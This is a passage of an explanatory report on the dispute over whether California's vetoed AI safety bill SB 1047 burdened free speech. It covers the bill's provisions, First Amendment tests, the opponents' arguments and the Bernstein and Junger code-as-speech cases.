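# The Dispute over Whether SB 1047 Restricted Speech by Regulating the Training and Release of AI Models

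## What was SB 1047, and when does a law restrict speech?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, some before training a model and others before releasing it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Some opponents objected to the bill under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. They argued that an AI model is a form of expression, so a rule about producing or publishing one would be a rule about speech. No court ruled on that claim because the bill never became law.

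### Training, weights and open release

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Programmers write the program but not the weights, of which a large model may have hundreds of billions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text of the bill, defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

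Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer starts from more or less arbitrary values, feeds the model data (for a language model, mostly text), measures the error in its predictions, and has the computer slightly adjust each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over an enormous body of data, on thousands of chips for weeks or months, produces a working model. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by continuing the same process with additional data, usually for a much shorter time.

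A developer can then offer the model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests, which lets it watch for misuse and cut people off. Or it can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them, which is called open release. Nobody can recall weights once they have spread, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune away its safeguards. Much of the dispute over speech arises because open release is where a developer most plainly publishes something and also where it has the least control over what follows.

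### From introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 in May. The bill then changed a good deal. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an 18 June hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a version with a new Frontier Model Division in the state government. Developers would have had to send the division yearly certifications of compliance and write safety plans that gave "reasonable assurance" against dangerous models.

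Legislators had removed much of this by September. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed the main changes: legislators dropped the new division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed criminal penalties for perjury, and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred. An objection from the spring or early summer may therefore concern wording that was not in the final bill.

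According to the action log of LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, the Assembly amended the bill on 19 and 22 August and passed it 48–16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 30–9. The bill reached the governor on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. He objected chiefly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

AI companies and researchers were on both sides. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two prominent California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, gave it measured support after some of the amendments, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed it. The objections that Kohler reported were about innovation, open development, the immaturity of safety science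 and whether the matter belonged to the federal government. They did not include free speech, which suggests that the constitutional argument was never the opponents' main one.

### What the bill covered

A model was "covered" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. Some of the bill's duties also applied to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model and copies combined with other software. In June 2024 the Assembly committee said the bill targeted models so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

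The harm that developers had to guard against was "critical harm", which a covered model or derivative had to cause or "materially enable". The definition had four branches:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
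- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did what would be a serious enough crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The California Legislature also excluded some harms. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. It also did not count if the model had been combined with other software and had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm. The provisions on precise instructions and publicly accessible information give the speech argument some basis in the text because they concern the information a model gives its users, while the thresholds depend only on computing and money.

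Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have forbidden the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have sued over violations.

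### How courts decide whether a law restricts speech

The First Amendment binds the states as well as Congress, but many laws affect speech without violating it. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, explains that a court usually starts by asking whether the government is regulating expression at all. If so, the court asks whether the law targets the message or something else, which largely determines the test the law must pass. Lawyers often spend more effort on choosing the test than on applying it.

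"Speech" in this sense includes writing, photographs, films and video games, and the Supreme Court also treats creating and disseminating expression as speech. The threshold question for AI is therefore whether a set of model weights is expression. If it is, producing and publishing the weights look like protected acts too.

However, most conduct is not expression, and a law does not count as a restriction on speech merely because it inconveniences a speaker. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply when New York enforced a public health law against premises that happened to house a bookshop.

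Expressive conduct falls between speech and ordinary conduct, and the First Amendment protects it because of what it communicates. The standard example is flag burning. In 1984, Gregory Lee Johnson burned an American flag outside Dallas City Hall at the end of a political march during the Republican National Convention, and Texas sentenced him to a year in prison for desecrating it. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals reversed the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that reversal in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989). The justices considered whether Johnson had intended to convey a particular message and whether people who saw the act were very likely to understand it. Given the setting, both were plainly true. The justices also repeated an earlier warning that an act does not become speech just because the person means something by it. They gave the example of a tired person who drags a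 flag through the mud and may express nothing by doing so.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that whether a law regulates speech depends on what it does in the case at hand, not on how the government describes it. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors and argued that the ban regulated treatment, which is conduct. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, successfully challenged that argument as it applied to her. The ruling came after SB 1047's defeat, and it weakens any defence of the bill that rests on the word "conduct" alone. But the majority accepted that laws regulating conduct may incidentally affect some speech without facing the hardest test, and a company that runs a data centre for months is arguably in a different position from Chiles.

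### Content-based laws and the three tests

A content-based law applies to expression because of its subject or message. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which a town had its strictest rules for temporary signs giving directions, looser rules for political signs, and the loosest for "ideological" signs. An official had to read a sign to know which rule applied, and the Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. A limit on the volume of music at a park bandshell is content-neutral, because it applies whatever the band is playing.

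Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, the hardest of the three tests. The government must prove that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. For example, the government proposed to apply a federal ban on "material support" for foreign terrorist groups to lawyers, doctors and others who wanted to give such groups training and expert advice. The government said that the ban addressed conduct. But as the Supreme Court recalled in the Colorado case, that application regulated speech based on its content, so it had to meet strict scrutiny.

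Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws and to many laws that burden speech only incidentally. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive option. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults. Adults have a right to see much of that material, so the age check burdened protected speech. The majority held that this burden was incidental to keeping the material from children and upheld the law.

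Rational-basis review is the most lenient test, and almost every law passes it. A court upholds the law if any reasonably conceivable facts could provide a rational basis for it. Courts apply this test to laws that raise no First Amendment issue and to bans on the few kinds of speech that the First Amendment has historically left unprotected, such as obscenity and fraud.

The choice between these tests can decide a case before a court weighs the evidence. Under either of the two harder tests, the government must show that the problem is real and not conjectural, and for a preventive restriction on speech, that the measure will materially help solve it. That would have been hard to show for a bill about catastrophes that had not yet happened. Under rational-basis review, California would have needed little more than a plausible account of the danger.

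SB 1047's defenders would have wanted courts to treat it as a law that mainly regulates non-expressive conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, but the case law is least settled for such laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* notes that the Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to them and sometimes something close to rational-basis review. So even a court that accepted the defenders' description of the bill might not have applied the more lenient test.

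### Prior restraint

The timing of a restriction matters too. Most penalties for speech come afterwards, once the speaker has had a chance to offer a defence. A prior restraint stops expression before it occurs, either by forbidding it or by requiring permission first. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because they resemble the press licensing of 16th- and 17th-century England, under which the government decided who could print and what. The Congressional Research Service cites as an example the Maryland board that screened films before cinemas could show them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out the procedural safeguards such a system needs to limit the danger of censorship.

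Not every licence raises this worry, since states also license businesses and professions for health and safety reasons unrelated to suppressing speech. The Assembly committee insisted in June 2024 that SB 1047 set up no licensing regime. The final text did not require developers to get official permission before releasing a model, but it did forbid some releases in advance.

Opponents who raised the First Amendment argued that code is expression and, by extension, so are model weights, so the bill burdened protected speech by putting conditions on making and publishing them. Defenders answered that the bill regulated conduct, such as training, testing and security, and the risk of grave harm, but not publication.

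## Who said the bill burdened speech, and what did they claim?

The First Amendment argument against SB 1047 came mainly from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington; Jess Miers, a law professor; and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association where Miers had earlier been legal counsel. Venture investors, many of whom back open-source AI companies, also campaigned hard against the bill, but they mostly wrote about liability, startups and open-source software and, in one case, about California's power to regulate interstate commerce.

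### The opponents who made the claim

Rinehart (2024) set out his case in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* on 14 May, a week before the Senate passed the bill. He complained that hardly anyone had discussed its "dubious constitutionality". He wrote that lower courts had held that software is a kind of speech, most importantly in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, two cases over the government's attempts in the 1990s to control encryption software. He also cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thought that a company that builds a dataset without breaching copyright or contract has a "good (though untested) argument" for a First Amendment right to train a large model on it. Rinehart had first made this case against proposals to pause AI development, and he thought it applied just as easily to most of SB 1047.

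He concluded that "a lot of it is probably illegal under the First Amendment anyway", though he acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never ruled on the matter. He listed the bill's duties at length, from cybersecurity to a "killswitch", but did not say which restricted speech. He was also describing an early version of the bill, which would have forbidden developers to start training a covered model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Legislators later dropped that ban.

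Rinehart (2024) returned to the subject on 9 September, when the bill was on the governor's desk. This time, in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, he wrote that the bill "likely runs afoul of the First Amendment", and he singled out one provision: "mandating a killswitch inherently involves the First Amendment". He did not explain why, beyond referring to his earlier writing and to Villasenor's. He also reported talking to about a dozen people campaigning for the bill. Only one knew of any First Amendment problem, because he had read Rinehart's work on it.

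Chamber of Progress made the claim most sharply, calling the bill an "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech – in this case, code" on an undated campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It predicted that the bill would join a growing list of California laws challenged under the First Amendment. It relied on two Supreme Court cases, *Reno v. ACLU*, about indecent material on the internet, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, about violent video games, and did not cite *Bernstein*. The group quoted Rinehart's May article and objected to certifications under penalty of perjury, so it probably wrote the page between mid-May and the amendments of late August.

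The constitutional point came last on that page, after complaints about startups, vague requirements and perjury. In a letter of 11 March to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chamber of Progress (2024) objected that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they could know what it could do, and that the bill favoured existing models over new ones, but it did not mention speech. The joint letter it signed in August asking Newsom for a veto did not mention speech either.

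In September 2024, Miers, by then at the University of Akron School of Law, wrote about the bill for Techdirt, a technology policy blog. In that article, *SB 1047*, she argued that restrictions on developing and releasing AI models "could infringe on the constitutional right to code", citing *Bernstein* as the main authority. She also made two speech arguments that Rinehart and Chamber of Progress had not. The first was that mandatory reporting chills expression, because companies disclose more guardedly when they expect regulators to read what they write. The second was that generative AI services, like social media platforms, are speech products, so rules aimed at the underlying models would raise the same First Amendment questions as rules about how a platform curates its feed.

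Like Chamber of Progress, Miers wrote little about speech. Most of her article was about costs to startups, liability for other people's modifications, and the delays audits would cause. Her account of the bill also mixed the final "reasonable care" standard with the "positive safety determination" from earlier drafts, which legislators had dropped.

Chamber of Progress quoted both Rinehart and Miers on its page, so these three sources were not independent. The argument therefore had narrower support than the number of times it appeared would suggest.

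### From code to weights

Rinehart, Miers and Chamber of Progress all wrote about "code" or "software". None of them argued, in these pieces, that the numbers produced by training are code in the relevant sense. But someone must have been making that argument by early June, because three law professors set out to answer it. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, attributed two theories to the bill's critics:

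- Weights resemble software code, code is speech under *Bernstein* and later cases, and so a law that hinders the distribution of weights is censorship.
- A model's outputs are themselves protected speech, and so California could not forbid the release of a model because it would give users instructions for making a bioweapon.

The fullest statement of the claim about weights came before most of the fight over SB 1047 and concerned federal policy. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, asked for public comment on models with openly available weights. Neil Chilson and Logan Whitehair replied on 27 March for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. The agency had not asked about free speech, but in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and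 Information Administration (NTIA)*, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) told it that the First Amendment limited what the government could do about open models.

Chilson and Whitehair began with the first ruling in *Bernstein*, from 1996, in which a federal district judge treated encryption source code as protected expression. The judge compared object code to the roll of a player piano. The roll directs a machine and no musician reads it, but the music on it is still expression. Chilson and Whitehair applied the same reasoning to weights, writing that "Like object code, model weights communicate information to a computer." They argued that weights can serve a practical function and still be speech, as recipes and do-it-yourself manuals do. They concluded that people who want to publish weights have a "protected speech interest" in doing so.

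They also attributed speech interests to websites that host open models, companies that run the models for others, developers who build applications on them, and people who use those applications to create something of their own. Separately, they argued that if the government required developers to condition a model before release so that it answered prompts in "government-preferred ways", that would be a content-based restriction and should face strict scrutiny.

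Two other organisations briefly mentioned the First Amendment in the same federal consultation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, took a milder position, advising that the government might need to tailor its policies on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT, 2024). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, mentioned the "thorny issue" of whether the government may regulate speech about making dangerous weapons, but set it aside.

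Chilson later opposed SB 1047, but on different grounds. He signed an open letter asking for a veto and added a message warning that companies would copy one another's precautions to avoid liability and that safety practice would stop improving. He did not mention speech, although he had written about it at length six months earlier.

### What Andreessen Horowitz argued

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm with more than $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Senator Wiener on 2 August 2024, after Wiener had publicly accused the firm of making inaccurate statements about the bill. Ramaswamy discussed the law more than the opponents who wrote the other letters covered here, but he did not mention the First Amendment anywhere in his letter's 14 pages and 42 footnotes.

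a16z (2024) did claim that the bill was unconstitutional. Its main ground was the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from burdening trade between states far more than the local benefits justify. The firm called the burdens "tremendous" and the benefits to California "essentially nil". It also objected that the bill would reach developers with no connection to California, although a state may normally legislate only for its own territory. And it complained of vagueness. The bill gave little guidance on what "reasonable assurance" of safety meant, for example, and a law can be unconstitutional if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. An opponent could make all of these points against a law on pesticides or lorries. None depends on whether an AI model is speech.

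The firm came close to a speech argument at several points. It wrote that uncertainty about the bill's terms would have a "chilling effect" on AI development, and in a footnote it cited *Reno* and *Doe v. Harris*, a Ninth Circuit case. In both First Amendment cases, the judges worried that people would hold back from speaking online. But Ramaswamy cited them for a point about developing AI, and introduced them with "cf.", which lawyers use for a source that supports a point only by analogy.

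a16z objected to the shutdown requirement because hackers could exploit kill switches, which it compared to backdoors in encryption. It did not argue that the state would be forcing anyone to write code. It also recalled the 1990s export controls on supercomputers, whose limits a modern smartphone would exceed, but did not mention the controls on encryption software that had led to *Bernstein*. To explain the success of American businesses, it wrote that they had long been "free to research, develop, innovate, and publish, largely unfettered by regulation", but it did not claim that they had a right to publish.

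The firm had sent its own comment to NTIA on 27 March, the same day as Chilson and Whitehair. In the August letter, it cited that comment as a source on the benefits of open-source models, including lower barriers to entry, more competition and less bias.

a16z's other statements about the bill made similar arguments. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview a16z published on 19 June, its general partner Anjney Midha called for "zero liability at the model layer" and for laws aimed at people who misuse models. He came closest to a claim about speech when he likened models to databases and other tools that give people "more efficient ways to express themselves", but he used the comparison to argue that models are neutral technology. In an open letter that Fortune (2024) quoted in July, a16z warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment, the expansion of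 AI and small businesses, rather than on speech.

The firm was willing to make First Amendment arguments. According to Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025), it told policymakers the following April that laws requiring AI developers to disclose information might be unconstitutional. It quoted the Supreme Court's warning that burdensome disclosure rules could chill protected commercial speech. That argument concerns forcing companies to make statements and does not depend on treating weights or training as expression.

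### Investors, startups and open-source advocates

Other investors and startup groups argued much as a16z did. In June 2024, more than 140 founders signed a letter organised by Y Combinator, a startup incubator. They warned that the bill could "gravely harm" California's ability to keep AI talent, according to Geek News Central's *Little tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported objections about open-source AI and competition, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) reported a complaint about vague language. None of the objections reported in these articles was about free speech.

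Two groups objected to the bill without claiming that it burdened speech. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 6 August, emphasising jobs, tax revenue and the $159 billion that California's AI startups had raised since 2020. It also objected to conflicting state and federal rules and to criminal penalties. A week later, the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *California AI Bill is Wrongheaded and Threatens American Innovation* (2024) argued that the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not foresee and so discourage them from open-sourcing advanced models.

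The joint letter that eight organisations sent to Newsom at the end of August, as published by NetChoice (2024), also makes no First Amendment argument. This is more surprising because the signatories, listed in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), included NetChoice, a trade association that has challenged several state internet laws under the First Amendment. The signatories objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", that the harms it addressed were theoretical and that nobody could work out the "average market price" of cloud computing. They may have thought a constitutional argument unlikely to persuade a governor worried about the state's economy, or they may have been saving it for court, but the letter contains no evidence for either explanation.

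Supporters of open-source AI had the most obvious reason to claim that the bill burdened speech, since it would have limited what they could publish. Mozilla (2024), which had commented on the bill with the open-source AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, spoke of "serious harms" to "the open-source ecosystem".

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI companies Answer.AI and fast.ai, made a more detailed case on 17 June in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). He distinguished releasing a model's weights and code from deploying the model, which means running it as part of a working system. He wrote that weights are a list of numbers that do nothing on their own, so harm can come only from deployment, and the law should regulate only that. He also argued that nobody could show an open model to be safe before release, because anyone can fine-tune it afterwards, so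 requiring developers to do so would amount to a ban.

Howard mentioned the First Amendment's protection of the press and the decision in *Reno* as examples of the United States choosing narrow laws over broad control of a new technology. But he presented them as lessons for legislators and did not claim that weights are protected speech. His argument also starts from the premise that weights are harmless by themselves, whereas the speech argument depends on their being expressive.

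The *Open Letter* that asked Newsom in September to veto the bill had 228 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and several people at Andreessen Horowitz. Its short text doesn't mention free speech. In the messages that signatories added, only Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of the open-source AI company Nous Research, came near the subject. He recalled that the government had once classified encryption as a munition, the history behind *Bernstein*. He concluded that companies would leave California and said that his own had begun to move its offices. Two other signatories wanted AI companies to be protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

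### "Chilling effects" without a speech claim

In these letters, opponents of SB 1047 often warned of a "chilling effect", usually meaning that the bill would reduce research or investment. In First Amendment law, the phrase means that people refrain from lawful speech because they fear punishment. Treating every use of the phrase as a speech claim would therefore overcount those claims.

Much of this criticism was repetitive. A June 2024 coalition letter, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and also as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, predicted "a chilling effect on AI research and development". NVCA used the same phrase in an almost identical sentence in August. The September veto letter repeats a16z's June sentence about investment and small businesses nearly word for word.

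A remark by Fei-Fei Li was closer to the legal meaning, because it concerned people who write code. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) quoted her as saying that developers who feared that someone might delete the programs they built on would be "much more hesitant to write code and collaborate". But her conclusion was about the damage to open-source development and academic research, not constitutional rights.

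Zoe Lofgren also opposed the shutdown requirement, in a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that kill switches would "decimate" the ecosystems around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. a16z called the requirement a security risk, Li and Lofgren objected to its effect on people who build on models, and only Rinehart connected it to the First Amendment.

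### The kinds of speech claim

The explicit claims differ in what they treat as speech and in which of the bill's duties they would affect. The table includes Chilson and Whitehair's federal comment because it spells out reasoning that the bill's opponents left implicit.

| Claim | Duty it concerns | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are code, and code is speech | Limits on open release | Chilson and Whitehair, about federal policy; unnamed critics, according to Salib and colleagues |
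| Training is the creation of speech | Duties before training | Chamber of Progress, about creating code; Rinehart, as a right to train on lawfully gathered data |
| The shutdown duty compels developers to write code | Building in a full shutdown | Rinehart, who did not spell out the reasoning |
| Release rules are a prior restraint | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Chamber of Progress, though it spoke of creating code; Miers objected to limits on release without using the term |
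| A model's outputs are speech | Safeguards against dangerous answers | Unnamed critics, according to Salib and colleagues; Chilson and Whitehair, about federal policy; Miers, by comparison with social media |
| Reporting duties chill expression | Safety protocols, audits and disclosure | Miers |

A developer could win on one of these claims and lose on the others. The claim that weights are speech because publishing them communicates something would help a company that releases its models openly much more than one that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. The claim about training would help both, since both have to train their models.

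The objection to the shutdown duty is that the state would be making people write something they otherwise would not have, whereas most of the other claims are about the state stopping people from expressing something. This objection may not depend on weights being speech, because programmers would presumably write the shutdown mechanism as ordinary software.

Calling the bill a prior restraint matters only if a court has already accepted that the weights, the code or the outputs are speech, so the label is not a separate reason to think the bill regulated speech.

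## What did Bernstein and later cases decide about computer code?

Several US appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, but they disagree about how much of it is, and they have let the government restrict code because of what it makes a computer do. SB 1047's opponents often cited *Bernstein*, in which an appeals court issued a favourable opinion in May 1999 and withdrew it less than five months later.

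### Snuffle and the export licence

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method he called Snuffle. Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. He described the method in a mathematical paper and in two programs written in C, and later wrote English instructions that were close to a word-for-word translation of the programs. He wanted to share this work with other scientists, so he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to "export" any of the materials. Officials conceded that the paper was exempt only after he had sued.

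Under the rules in force by the time of the appeal, "export" included posting encryption software on the internet where a foreigner could reach it. The same source code needed a licence on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a refusal in court.

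Bernstein sued in February 1995, and Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal district judge in San Francisco, ruled for him three times. In April 1996 she held that his source code was speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (1996), a digital rights group on Bernstein's side, said no US court had held this before. That December she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was a prior restraint. By then, President Clinton had moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept much the same policy, and in August 1997 Patel ruled against the new regulations as well. According to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case history from the University of Michigan's Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She then suspended the order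 while the government appealed.

### Why the Ninth Circuit panel sided with Bernstein

On 6 May 1999, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the opinion.

Bernstein challenged the whole licensing scheme without having applied for a licence. The Supreme Court allows such a challenge if officials have broad power to favour some speakers over others and if the thing they license has "a close enough nexus to expression". Officials plainly had that power, because "national security and foreign policy interests" could justify almost any refusal. The harder issue was whether encryption source code is expression.

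Judge Fletcher decided that source code is expressive, largely because of how cryptographers use it. People write source code in a language that other programmers can read, and a computer cannot run it until a compiler has translated it into object code. Bernstein submitted statements from cryptographers and programmers who said that source code lets them set out an algorithm exactly and lets colleagues test it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Fletcher compared this use of code to a mathematician's use of equations or an economist's use of graphs.

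Snuffle was also an unusually good example of code as expression. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything as it stood, because Bernstein had left out the hash function, which the user had to supply. He was partly making a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, and he wanted to show how easily someone could turn a hash function into an encryption program.

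The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher answered that source code controls nothing until someone compiles it. More importantly, she wrote, the government's argument implied that "even one drop" of direct functionality would cancel any protection the expression had. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government unlimited power to restrain speech.

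She also rejected a comparison between the export rules and general laws such as building codes. A city could misuse its building permits to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but it would rarely have the chance. The export rules explicitly covered source code and regularly put cryptographers' work before officials.

The Ninth Circuit found that the scheme licensed expression, so it applied the safeguards from *Freedman*, the film censorship case. A restraint may last only for a short, fixed period, and a court must be able to review it quickly. The censor must also go to court and carry the burden of proof, although judges dispute whether that requirement applies to every licensing scheme. The export rules failed the requirements for time limits and court review, which was enough to decide the case. A prior restraint can survive if publication would directly and immediately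 endanger national security, but the government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would.

Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The panel did not hold that all software is expressive, and she added that "much of it surely is not". The panel left open whether object code is expression, since Bernstein's case did not involve any, and whether the rules were content-based. The government lost because the scheme had three features together: it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion, and lacked procedural safeguards. The panel left Patel's whole order in place, including the part covering object code, but only because separating out the invalid part of the regulations would have meant rewriting them.

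Even in Bernstein's best appellate result, two of the three judges thought the First Amendment did not protect source code's function of controlling computers. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but agreed with the dissent on this point. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a building tool. He accepted that academics sometimes use it to express ideas, but thought almost everyone else wants it to encrypt messages.

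### How the case ended

After the ruling, the Commerce Department told exporters that its controls remained in effect, and the government asked for a rehearing. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) also withdrew Fletcher's opinion, so the opinion is not binding, although other judges may still find its reasoning persuasive.

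The larger panel never heard the case. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) relaxed the controls. People who published non-commercial encryption source code no longer needed a licence. They only had to email the government the web address or send it a copy. In April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel.

Bernstein filed a new complaint arguing that the remaining rules were still too burdensome, and he continued to rely on the 1999 opinion. The Department of Justice's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002) objected that he was citing a decision that "no longer exists". The brief argued for one side, but Hug's order confirms that point.

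At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer said that regulators did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances and dismissed the case in July 2003, without deciding whether the rules then in force were constitutional. She found that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue, because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quoted her as saying he could return to court if such a threat arose.

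The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse therefore lists the government as the winner, although by then Bernstein could post his source code without a licence, which was most of what he had wanted. Lawyers can still cite Patel's opinions, as Chilson and Whitehair did in their comment on open AI models. But a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the licensing rules she struck down no longer exist. A challenge to SB 1047 would probably have begun in a federal court in California, and *Bernstein* left no binding appellate precedent there on whether code is speech.

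### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his course. The Commerce Department told him that four of his programs fell under the rules. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the department also decided that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software.

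Junger sued without applying for a licence and lost at first. In 1998 Judge James Gwin held that encryption source code is "inherently functional" and that people nearly always export it to transfer a capability, not to communicate ideas. Nelson quoted this reasoning in his *Bernstein* dissent.

In April 2000 three judges of the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, unanimously reversed Gwin's decision. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. They compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* quotes a lawyer named Vasvari as saying that no federal appeals court had previously decided that the First Amendment protects programming languages. His claim was fair because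 the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its decision in *Bernstein*.

The Sixth Circuit treated source code as speech regardless of what the code does, but said function mattered to how far the government could regulate it. The judges chose intermediate scrutiny as the test for such regulation but did not apply it themselves. The government had relaxed its rules three months earlier, so they told the lower court to decide first whether Junger could still challenge the new version as a whole.

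*Junger* is better authority than *Bernstein* for the claim that source code is speech, because it is broader and was never withdrawn. But the *Junger* court did not hold that the encryption controls were unconstitutional.

### Universal City Studios v. Corley

The next major case tested whether the government could restrict code that counts as speech when it had a strong reason to do so. Film studios encrypted their DVDs to prevent copying, and a program called DeCSS could undo the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program online in source code and object code. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law against distributing tools that get around such protections.

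The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, accepted that DeCSS was speech covered by the First Amendment. But he held that the Act targeted the program's function, and he ordered Corley not to post it or knowingly link to other sites that did. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, upheld the order in *Universal v. Corley*.

Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later ruling on files for printing guns, set out how the Second Circuit had reasoned. It had asked with whom a programmer was communicating:

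- Instructions to a computer are never speech for First Amendment purposes.
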